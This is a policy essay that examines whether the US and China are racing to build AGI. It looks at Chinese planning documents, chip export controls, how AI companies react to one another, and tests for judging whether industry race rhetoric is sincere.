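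The 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, says the government will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", in the translation that appears in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a forum post. The writer complains that AGI gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) still counts the plan as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. So Beijing had almost no declared AGI policy before March 2026 and has had a very small one since. The Chinese term is also less loaded than the English one. Transformer translates it more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests something useful in many industries.

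AI as a whole takes up much more of the plan. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the previous plan. He also points to the plan's mention of "fierce international competition" and its striking similarities with the American AI Action Plan. Both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and want to speed up its development and spread. They differ most over the role of the state, which Beijing wants to enlarge. Chinese officials clearly believe they are in a competition, but these documents don't show that its goal is AGI.

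Whether China has pooled its computing power depends on what counts as pooling. Transformer calls centralising compute a necessary condition for a serious state-led effort to build AGI, and finds no concerted move to do so. Yet the Five-Year Plan continues work on a National Unified Computing Power Network. Kendra Schaefer, a partner at Trivium China, writes in the DigiChina forum that the network pools compute nationally and sends work to data centres with spare capacity. Local governments had rushed to build data centres, often without regard for power supply or demand, and many state-owned firms kept their own small facilities. The network is meant to reduce waste of the computing power the country already has.

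In an AGI project, the government would probably reserve the best chips for one or two developers instead, leaving most other users with less. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the forum, notes that Chinese planners are also exploring very large computing clusters. These would suit frontier training better than a network of scattered data centres. But the same plan includes measures to make compute cheaper for small and medium-sized firms. If Beijing's aims changed, how it allotted the large clusters might reveal the change before any official document did.

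If a plan centred on adoption means that Beijing isn't racing for AGI, it is doubtful that the Trump administration is either, however often officials use the word "race". Transformer quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks saying that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack". Rendall and colleagues add that the US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which they take as a sign that Washington has not raced consistently either.

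### The argument that the race began as a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, made the best-known case against the story of a US-China race in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes at length. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," he writes, and he thinks one is missing. He argues that the story of a US-China race to dominate the world began as "a fiction" and in important ways still is one, because almost everyone promoting its stronger forms is in the West and it doesn't match how China develops or talks about AI. He does see a race to AGI, but mostly between American companies.

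Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes less than the title suggests. In the strong version of the story, AI speeds up AI research, and the leader can eventually hold its advantage indefinitely. He finds it plausible that AI will reach that point, but disputes that China is trying to get there first.

He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, gave more evidence in The Wire China in 2025. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers were unconvinced that AGI was imminent, and thought current methods were a promising step but probably not enough. The country's leaders had not made AGI a national target. They wanted AI to help the economy move away from cheap exports, and there was no sign of major investment in a Chinese Manhattan Project. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that the two countries will keep competing over AI, as they do over much else.

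Other observers of China describe similar priorities. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt the method of training ever larger language models, on which Silicon Valley has bet most of its money. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, both argue that true AGI would have to act in the physical world.

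This is a good case about the central government in 2025, but the sources are not fully independent. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the article in The Wire China and the research behind Transformer's account, and Rendall and colleagues rely on his work for much of what they say about the American story of a race. The Wire China article also came out before the Five-Year Plan, and advisers who doubted AGI in 2025 may have changed their minds as models improved. *Against racing to AGI*, which also concluded in July 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, acknowledged that the rhetoric had shifted toward a race and that some people already believed there was one.

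There were signs of change even then. Amadori and colleagues mention a 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) investment programme for AI and robotics, and reports that China had warned its AI leaders against travelling to the United States in case they gave away secrets or were detained. Rendall and colleagues count the lack of nuclear-style secrecy as evidence that there is no race, so more secrecy should count as evidence of one.

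### Chinese companies near the frontier

Transformer reports that the chief executives of three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, have all said they want AGI. Alibaba's has called it the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg headline that Amadori and colleagues cite. Ambitious announcements can attract investors and engineers in China as easily as in the US, so what the companies have built is better evidence.

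DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons in steps before answering, on the day of President Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Its low cost caused a sensation. Amodei told ChinaTalk soon afterwards that people had misunderstood it. He said the cost of reaching a given level of performance was already falling about fourfold a year, and DeepSeek was on the same curve, although it had made some important innovations. The new development, in his view, was that a Chinese company could now make frontier or near-frontier models, as three to five American companies already could. He said that whether DeepSeek kept up would depend on how many chips it could get.

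After DeepSeek, a batch of Chinese models released around Lunar New Year 2026 performed within a few percent of the leading American models at about a tenth of the price, according to Graylin. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China published in May, put American systems "at least several months ahead" but warned that such estimates were uncertain. Both can be right, since a few points on a test may take months to gain. Comparisons between publicly available models can also miss part of an American lead. In April, for example, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model, which can find and exploit software flaws, only to selected partners. One Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had "mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun".

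Anthropic's paper describes two versions of 2028, the year by which the company expects transformative AI systems to have arrived. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American models, a practice known as distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, the United States has done neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic thinks the second scenario would be less safe because such close competition would pressure companies on both sides to release models without prudent testing and make governments afraid to regulate them.

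A longer lead could instead allow time for caution. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country two years ahead might use six months of its lead to make its own systems safe. That would be a form of pacing, but he presented it as something the United States could do only after it had pulled ahead.

Anthropic competes with the companies it describes and accuses them of industrial espionage, so its account needs outside support. There is some support for its claims about capability. Graylin thinks Washington has misdiagnosed the race, yet he puts Chinese models at least as close to American ones as Anthropic does. There is less support for its claims about China's aims. Anthropic argues that the Communist Party is highly motivated to make China the leading AI power and has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips, but a government that wanted AI in every factory might spend that much too.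 Anthropic also treats adoption and exports as separate fronts of the competition, and warns that the word "race" can give a false impression of a finish line.

The military evidence has a similar gap, because an army that uses today's models isn't necessarily trying to build AGI. In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), Triolo wrote that all the companies developing China's most advanced models were civilian, with few or no links to the armed forces. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military has bought commercial AI systems and used DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Both accounts could be true, since an army can adapt a civilian model, particularly one that anyone can download.

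For now, the Chinese companies may be better described as "chasing" than "racing". In January 2026, the Lowy Institute described them as "doggedly in pursuit" and thought they could probably follow closely if American companies reached superintelligence. A close follower limits how long the leader's advantage lasts, even if it doesn't intend to take the lead.

### Low spending and scarce chips

Sceptics of the race often point to spending, since one might expect Chinese companies to spend more if they were racing for AGI. Transformer notes that Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

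The comparison with Zhipu exaggerates the difference, because Zhipu is a start-up, whereas Alibaba can pay for AI out of its shopping and cloud businesses. In February 2025 Alibaba said it would spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That is still far below American levels, and some of it will serve ordinary cloud customers. Official figures are also hard to interpret. Chinese banks had lent 3.63 trillion yuan to small and medium-sized technology firms by the end of 2025, according to Triolo, but those firms do much besides AI.

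A larger problem is that the United States restricts what Chinese companies can buy. If a company would pay for a million advanced chips but can get only 50,000, its accounts will show the cost of 50,000, and an outsider may conclude that it didn't want the rest. Amodei used roughly these numbers in 2025, when he repeated an outside estimate that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of various kinds and said that a million would cost close to $100 billion. He thought export controls could not stop companies from smuggling chips in the tens of thousands, but could stop them from buying a million.

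Chinese executives describe their position in much the same way. "Money has never been the problem for us," DeepSeek's chief executive has said. "Bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." A supporter of the controls quoted him in a debate, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Chinese production can't fill the gap soon. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the computing power produced by Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Those percentages don't compare the two countries' total supplies, because American companies also use chips from Google and Amazon, and Chinese companies get foreign chips by other routes.

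Those other routes are evidence that Chinese companies want more compute than they can buy at home. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. If the charges are true, the equipment in that case was worth more than all the money Zhipu has raised. Anthropic also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, train their leading models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which the export rules don't cover.

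But companies need chips to serve customers as well as to train models, and a national campaign to put AI agents everywhere would use enormous numbers of them. A shortage can also change companies' goals. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it wouldn't make sense for Chinese labs to bet everything on scale when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. On that account, the focus on wide use is sincere but partly a result of the controls, and it might weaken if chips became plentiful.

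Looser export controls offer a way to test this. If Chinese companies used licensed chips such as the H200 mainly for much larger training runs, that would suggest that they had wanted to reach the frontier but lacked the chips. If they used most of the chips to serve customers, the sceptics' reading would be more plausible.

Beijing has responded to the controls by seeking independence from American suppliers. The previous Five-Year Plan came out before the broad chip restrictions of 2022, and Triolo finds the new one far more explicit about breaking bottlenecks and relying on Chinese technology. The arrival of ChatGPT and its successors between the two plans could also explain some of the change. Still, China has adjusted its policy in response to at least one American move, which makes it harder to treat Chinese conduct as fixed.

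### How AI companies respond to one another

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) calls both the race between countries and the race between companies "barely controlled". The race between companies is much easier to document. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has written that the company is starting to aim past AGI to superintelligence, and Meta has set up a laboratory to pursue it. Anthropic predicted in a pitch to investors, which Amadori and colleagues quote from a press report, that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Companies that believe this have a strong reason to watch their competitors.

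Google's response to ChatGPT is the most famous example. OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022, and within a month The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it would take when releasing AI. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, the day before Microsoft unveiled a version of Bing that used OpenAI's technology. Google had already built conversational models but had been reluctant to release them to the public, and ChatGPT made it more willing to do so.

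Three years later, the pressure was on OpenAI instead. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and about two weeks afterwards Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI, according to press reports of an internal memo. He postponed other work, including advertising, to focus on improving ChatGPT.

The timing of a launch is weak evidence by itself, because companies in every industry try to upstage competitors. Cutting tests short is stronger evidence, since the company gives up some assurance that its product is safe. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post later reported that staff had squeezed the safety testing into about a week. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that people who once had months to test OpenAI's models now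 had days because of competition. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. That may explain part of the change, but not why the company used the saved time to release sooner instead of testing more.

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to stop training is more recent and harder to dismiss, because an executive cited competitors' speed as a reason. A company has an interest in blaming its rivals for an unpopular choice, but Anthropic did give up a public safety commitment and take criticism for it.

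American companies also react to Chinese ones. After DeepSeek released R1, Altman welcomed the competition and said OpenAI would bring forward some of its releases. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that strong open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI led American companies, including OpenAI, to change their decisions about which models to publish. So even if the Chinese government isn't racing for AGI, Chinese products can add to the race among American companies.

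### Building, racing and refusing to slow

"They are building" is the easiest claim to prove. Competitive models are enough, and Chinese companies have produced them since at least R1.

The claim that "they are racing for AGI" also requires evidence that they are trying to build AGI and are sacrificing something for speed. The leading American companies have given evidence of both. Some Chinese companies have declared the aim, and their efforts to get around the chip controls suggest that they will accept considerable expense and risk to keep up. For the Chinese state, the public evidence of the aim is half a sentence in a plan mainly about other uses of AI. A secret programme is possible, and governments have misjudged their rivals' weapons programmes before, but anyone alleging one would need stronger evidence than the quality of Chinese chatbots.

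The claim that "they would not slow if we did" is about something that hasn't happened, so counting models or chips can't establish it. The best evidence would be how a rival behaved after someone else slowed down, or what it offered in negotiations. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that he understood Chinese officials had shown little interest when an American delegation raised AI safety, though he had not been present. He expected the two countries to race "by default". Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, writing the same year, saw a "strong appetite" in China for cooperation on risks. They pointed to a new Chinese association for AI safety and a government action plan that called for global technical standards. Neither account settles the question, because a government gives up much less by discussing standards than by slowing its companies, and officials' lack of interest in one delegation's concerns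 doesn't show how Beijing would answer a real offer. Beijing's replies to the 2026 calls for a slowdown come closer to testing the claim.

Amodei qualified his prediction by saying that a truly convincing demonstration of danger to civilisation might change what both governments did, and he urged people who wanted a pause to produce such a demonstration. On that view, the rival's refusal to slow down depends on its beliefs about the risk, which new evidence could change.

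The way companies have reacted to one another also counts against the claim that any of them would carry on at the same speed whatever its rivals did. Google moved faster because of OpenAI, and OpenAI later changed its priorities because of Google. A company whose speed depends on its competitors might slow down if they did. But reacting to a threat doesn't show that a company would reciprocate restraint, and it might use the opportunity to get ahead.

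Distillation raises another difficulty for the claim that China would race ahead if the United States slowed down. Anthropic argues that Chinese companies stay close partly by training on the answers of American models. If so, slower American progress would leave them with less to copy. They could still use their own talented engineers and methods to close the remaining gap, but to get ahead they would have to build better models than the American ones with far fewer chips. They might manage that during a long enough pause, since Amodei thought Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years. But anyone who says that China depends on American models and would still race ahead during a slowdown of a year or two has to explain where the extra speed would come from.

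## Checking who gains from the claim and when it is made

Evidence about a rival can show whether a race claim is true, but it can't show why someone makes it. Biggs would ask what the speaker would do if the rival were ready to slow down. Since that situation rarely arises, an outsider has to work from what speakers have already said and done. Five questions help to tell whether a race claim is the speaker's real reason or a justification:

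1. Does the speaker make the claim mainly when a rule, subsidy or contract is at stake?
2. Does the speaker revise the claim, or the policy it supports, when the facts change?
3. Do people use the same claim to support opposite policies, each in line with their own interests?
4. Does the speaker look for evidence about the rival?
5. Does the speaker accept the costs that the claim would require if it were true?

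An honest person could do badly on any one of these, so the answers mean more together and over several years.

### Rules, contracts and the timing of the China argument

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook (now Meta), testified to the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. According to Transformer, he called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" and argued that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". A photographer captured his notes, which included a reply in case a senator asked about splitting up Facebook. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, quotes the reply as "break up strengthens Chinese companies". Two years earlier Zuckerberg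 had gone jogging in Tiananmen Square while Facebook was courting the Chinese government.

Other companies took up the argument as Congress considered new laws. In 2021 an industry lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper describing several antitrust bills as a threat to national security. Twelve former senior defence officials followed with a similar letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies. In 2022 an executive at the US Chamber of Commerce objected to a federal privacy bill, saying America was "in a global race with China to lead the world in AI".

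By 2024 the threatened rules concerned AI itself. California's SB 1047 would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Opponents also made many ordinary economic arguments, as Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* acknowledges. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill for other stated reasons, mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were. The next year the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that supporters of the ban warned America would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

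The argument has since moved into election campaigns. In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign group that can spend unlimited amounts). It raised over $100 million for candidates who share the industry's aims and campaigns against policies that it thinks would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two super PACs of its own. It had already put more than $85 million into the American Edge Project, according to Responsible Statecraft. That group called AI regulation "pro-China legislation" in its advertisements.

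Transformer's account of this history draws on a study by Liu, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Snell and Hashim, who traced how the industry used the China argument to seek export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of New America told the magazine. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favour regulating AI change their position when he brings up China, and start saying that "we need to beat the Chinese".

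The timing of a claim about China proves little by itself, because Congress holds hearings when it is considering new laws, and honest and dishonest witnesses alike will raise China then. The range of rules the claim is used against is more suspicious. Between 2018 and 2025, companies and their allies cited Chinese competition as a reason to oppose consent requirements for facial recognition, the break-up of Facebook, a privacy law, safety tests and the right of states to regulate AI. Chinese competition could be relevant to all of these, but each objection would need its own explanation of how the measure would slow American companies down. A few speakers gave one. In a 2021 paper, the lobby group said that one bill would restrict mergers by American companies but not foreign ones, which is at least specific enough to check.

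Government contracts are another reason to question claims about a race. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, said that either "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". Both companies pressed for a bigger Pentagon budget for AI. Scale won a defence contract worth $249 million in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Both men had a great deal to gain, but people who are worried about China may also be more likely to start or join a defence company.

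#### The executive order of May 2026

A decision by President Trump offers a rare chance to compare a public reason with a private one. In May 2026, he called off at the last minute the signing of an executive order that would have created some oversight of powerful new AI models, but no licensing system. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead, PYMNTS reported.

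Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the discussions who gave a different main reason for Trump's objection to the order, which was that he "just hates regulation". The same person said David Sacks "hated" the order too. If the source is right about Trump, he would have objected even if China had no AI industry, and the race was a justification. But this is one anonymous person's interpretation of Trump's motives, and someone who dislikes regulation can also worry about China.

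The accounts of who lobbied against the order are also mixed. According to Semafor, Zuckerberg, Sacks and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, persuaded the White House to drop it. Musk denied pressing for this. Fortune (2026) described Sacks as believing both that federal regulation would hurt American technology companies and that the country may be in an existential race with China. When a person holds both beliefs, it may be impossible to tell which one explains their position, since both have always supported the same one.

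### Sam Altman's "AGI Manhattan Project"

In 2017, Sam Altman began telling US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", according to a New Yorker investigation summarised in Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep pace. When officials asked how he knew about the project, he replied, "I've heard things." One official who looked into the matter concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

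This case raises doubts on several of the tests. Altman wanted money, the alarming claim was a reason to give it to him, and his answer about the source gave officials nothing to check. Eight years later, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke still saw no sign of major investment in a Chinese Manhattan Project.

Landymore goes further, writing that the official thought Altman had made it all up. The quoted words don't quite support that. Someone can build a sales pitch on a rumour he believes, and an anxious American might have taken China's AI plan of that July for the start of such a project. The official's view is also only one unnamed person's opinion. Still, if the New Yorker's reporting is correct, Altman asked for billions based on a claim he couldn't or wouldn't document.

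The same investigation describes a "countries plan" discussed inside OpenAI that year. Brockman reportedly suggested that the company could raise money by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later at Anthropic, compared the idea to a prisoner's dilemma in which every country would have to fund OpenAI. OpenAI called this characterisation "ridiculous", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, and said staff had only discussed ways to encourage cooperation between nations. The New Yorker says documents from the time show that the plan was real and popular with executives, who dropped it after employees talked of quitting. OpenAI's denial concerns the countries plan, so it doesn't settle what Altman knew about China.

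### OpenAI's wish list for the Action Plan

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for the AI Action Plan. Transformer found that the submission mentions China more than 30 times and brings it into every policy proposal. OpenAI cited the need to beat China as a reason to build data centres faster, to use more AI in government and to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. It warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

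The copyright request shows how to analyse such an argument. Authors and newspapers, including The New York Times, were suing OpenAI for training models on their work without permission. OpenAI's defence was fair use, the American legal rule that allows some copying without the owner's consent. In the submission, it argued that if Chinese developers had unrestricted access to data and American companies lacked fair use, the race would be effectively over.

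Even if American companies need publishers' data to stay ahead of China, it doesn't follow that they should get it for free. Congress could require publishers to license their work to AI developers at a set price, so that OpenAI and its competitors would still get the data but would have to pay for it. A company that cared only about staying ahead of China should find that acceptable so long as the price didn't slow it down. OpenAI could reply that licensing millions of works would take too long or that small developers couldn't afford it. Those are serious objections, but they concern the practicality of licensing, and the race claim alone doesn't support them.

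The data-centre request fits the race claim better, because more computing power helps a company train larger models. But it would help OpenAI's business just as much. When a proposal serves the speaker and the country equally well, an outsider can't tell which one the speaker had in mind, so proposals that serve only one of them are better evidence of the speaker's motive.

### Speakers who keep their conclusion when the facts change

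For years, opponents of antitrust and privacy laws argued that China let its technology companies grow without restraint. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said in 2019 that Chinese companies "are not going to be broken up". Beijing then began to discipline them, fining Alibaba a record $2.8 billion in April 2021 and passing a series of data protection laws. The American lobby group published its paper against the antitrust bills five months after the fine.

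The AI Now Institute calls this development awkward for people who use China as an argument against regulation. Their one possible reply is that stricter rules might have made China a stronger competitor, since some analysts think Beijing used the threat of enforcement to push companies to follow its industrial policy. But an American who gave that reply would have to admit that regulation can serve a national strategy.

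Witnesses have also argued against American rules because China regulates too much. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often appealed to rivalry between countries and that several senators took up the theme. Rijul Gupta, who ran the AI company DeepMedia, told one hearing that something had to be done, but he cautioned against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". People have therefore cited both China's rules and its supposed lack of rules as reasons not to regulate. Different people made the two arguments, and each may have been sincere, but together the arguments let the industry cite China against regulation whether China has few rules or many.

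Claims about who is ahead have been just as flexible. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks said it showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to repeal President Biden's AI order. In May 2026 Trump said America was leading everybody, and gave that as his reason for postponing a new AI order. It is consistent to want to close a gap when behind and protect a lead when ahead. But in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a side that is well ahead has the least to gain from hurrying, so someone who reasons from the state of the race should at least consider easing off as the lead grows.

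Facial recognition allows an unusually clear comparison between Zuckerberg's warning to Congress about falling behind Chinese companies and what Facebook later did. In November 2021 the company shut down its facial recognition system and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people. It cited public concern and uncertainty about regulation, and it had recently settled a privacy lawsuit in Illinois for $650 million. Chinese companies were still using the technology, but Facebook evidently cared less about falling behind them than about the problems of continuing to use it.

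Altman's change of position is harder to interpret. In 2023 he proposed to the Senate a new federal agency to license and audit powerful AI models. In May 2025 he returned for a hearing about beating China, as Fortune (2025) recounted, and The Washington Post reported that he called the idea of requiring government approval for new releases "disastrous" for America's lead. In between, according to figures Abiri cites, the gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a sincere person might well have become more worried about delay. But the new administration also disliked licensing, so we can't tell from his testimony alone whether he changed his position out of concern about China or to suit the administration.

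### Two opposite chip policies from one premise

Anthropic and Nvidia both say that America must stay ahead of China in AI. Anthropic concludes that the government should stop Chinese companies from buying advanced chips, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, concludes that the government should let them buy more. Dario Amodei said of chip sales to China, "It is mortgaging our future as a country," at a September 2025 event covered in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Nvidia has called export controls "misguided" and said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Sacks sided with Nvidia, arguing that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own.

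Each company favours the policy that suits its business. Export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and looser controls give Nvidia more customers. But the disagreement goes back to different beliefs about AI, so it doesn't show that the race claim is empty. If AGI is close and will give whoever builds it a lasting advantage, every chip sold to China is dangerous. If AGI is far off, the prize is to have the world depend on American technology, and a foreign customer is an asset. Transformer notes that the case for cutting off China's chip supply weakens once AGI is no longer the goal of the race.

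A better test of each position is whether its supporters will say what would change their minds. If Sacks is right, Chinese companies will buy American chips instead of Chinese ones, and China's own chipmakers will grow more slowly as a result. He ought to reconsider if sales resumed and Beijing invested heavily in Huawei anyway, and Anthropic ought to if Chinese developers used most of their extra chips to serve customers.

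The contradictions are more troubling when the same person or government takes both sides. The Action Plan's cover carried the words "Winning the Race", but Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that the administration angered Washington's national security experts by letting Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chips to China. The administration planned to take 15% of the revenue. Sacks could explain this by saying that winning the race means selling chips. The sales are harder to reconcile with the belief, which Fortune attributes to him, that the race may be existential. Someone who thinks the country's survival depends on staying ahead would normally hesitate to sell chips to its rival, and would certainly not treat a modest safety rule at home as the greater danger.

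People can use the same event to argue for different policies. Liu and Widder (2026) recall in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* that after R1 came out, Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". Schumer used the release to argue for more bipartisan effort on AI, Sacks used it to defend deregulation, and Amodei used it to argue for stricter chip controls.

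### Meta's open models and the price of taking China seriously

Someone who believes that China must not get ahead should be willing to give something up to prevent it. Meta funded warnings about China while publishing the weights of its Llama models, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early version of Llama for military use. Meta said that its terms forbade this, and that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing more than a trillion dollars to surpass the United States. Meta was now citing the size of the Chinese effort, previously used as a reason to fear regulation, as a reason not to worry about giving China a model.

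Zuckerberg argued for openness on national grounds some months before the Reuters report. He wrote that China's spies would probably steal closed models anyway, so secrecy would mostly hurt American universities and small businesses. He may be right, but Meta already wanted to publish its models for commercial reasons, so it gave up nothing by acting on this argument.

A financial stake in a claim can be both evidence of sincerity and a source of bias. Leopold Aschenbrenner founded a hedge fund shortly after publishing his 2024 essay on the race to superintelligence. The fund invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and manages over $1.5 billion according to Transformer. Betting on his forecast showed that he believed it, but also gave him a reason to want governments and investors to keep believing it.

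### How a sincere person can rationalise

Most of the people in these cases probably believe what they say. In a conversation at Brookings, a Washington think tank, two experts discussed how people use the idea of a race to advance other goals, but one stressed that some people on both sides "absolutely see this as a race". Psychologists have studied how people can sincerely come to believe what suits them.

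Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford, called one such process moral disengagement. In his account, people usually avoid doing harm because they expect to condemn themselves afterwards. They can switch off this self-condemnation without changing their moral standards, by coming to see the conduct or their part in it differently. He described eight ways of doing this in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), and at least four of them have close counterparts in race rhetoric:

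- Moral justification presents the harmful act as serving a worthy purpose, such as the defence of democracy.
- Advantageous comparison sets it beside something worse. Karp's choice between "we own AI" and "our adversaries" own it is an example.
- Displacement of responsibility treats the act as forced by someone else, as when a company says its competitors leave it no choice.
- Diffusion of responsibility spreads the blame so widely that nobody feels much of it. If five companies are taking the same risk, each can regard its own share as small.

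Bandura and two colleagues tested the effect of shared responsibility in a 1975 experiment. Students chose how strong an electric shock to give people who made poor decisions. Some students believed their own choice set the level, while others thought the apparatus would average the choices of three people. Those who shared responsibility chose stronger shocks. In a later study of American prisons, Bandura and others found that staff who carried out executions showed more moral disengagement than colleagues who did not. That comparison can't show whether the work changed the staff or attracted people who already thought that way.

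However, a reason can fit these mechanisms and still be good. A soldier in a just war also thinks that he is serving a worthy purpose and that the alternative is worse, and some companies do have little choice. Bandura's account explains why race claims would comfort people who fear that their work is dangerous, so those claims need more checking than uncomfortable ones would.

Motivated reasoning explains how the checking goes wrong. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people can believe what they want to only if they can build a case that would persuade a reasonable observer. So they search their memories for favourable facts, judge unfavourable ones more harshly and feel that they have been objective. The claim of a race with China suits this process well, because there are always enough facts to build a case and much of the contrary evidence is in Chinese.

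Merely being assigned a side can change how people read evidence, even when they are paid to be accurate. In a 1995 experiment, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the documents from a real lawsuit over a road accident and asked one to play the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each guessed what a judge had awarded, with a cash bonus for accuracy, and then the pair negotiated. When people learned their roles before reading the documents, plaintiffs guessed much higher than defendants and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles after reading, the guesses were closer and only 6% failed to settle.

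Engineers and founders of AI companies usually accept the job and the shares before they consider the company's case for speed. It therefore matters whether speakers look for evidence about the rival, especially evidence that could prove them wrong. Anthropic does fairly well here. In its paper on competition with China, it warned that estimates of the American lead were uncertain, which a company wouldn't volunteer if it only wanted to frighten people.

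### What a motive can prove

A race claim can be true even if the developer making it gains from it and makes it at a convenient time. A baker who says that people need to eat is right, though he gains from saying so. C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" for explaining why people hold a mistaken view before showing that it is mistaken, and critics of race rhetoric sometimes do this.

Listeners learn less from a claim when the speaker gains from it. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival is racing. A lobbyist would say the rival is racing in 95% of the cases where it is true and 90% of those where it is false. Hearing the lobbyist should raise the listener's estimate only to 51%, because 95/(95 + 90) is about 0.51. An independent analyst who would say it in 80% of the true cases and 20% of the false ones should raise it to 80%. The lobbyist's statement is almost no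 evidence for the claim, but it isn't evidence against it, so the listener still has to examine the rival.

Abiri avoids Bulverism by taking the security argument for deregulation on its own terms. He points out that it needs three further assumptions: that a lead will last, that regulation slows innovation, and that extra speed without safeguards makes a country safer. He argues that all three are false, and only then uses the interests of companies and politicians to explain why the argument survives. His evidence is weakest on whether regulation slows innovation, since much of the research concerns environmental rules, and a factory that installs cleaner equipment is a poor model for a company that has to delay an AI system by several months. But he is right to ask the question, because a claim that China is racing has no bearing on SB 1047 until somebody estimates how much time the required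 tests would take.

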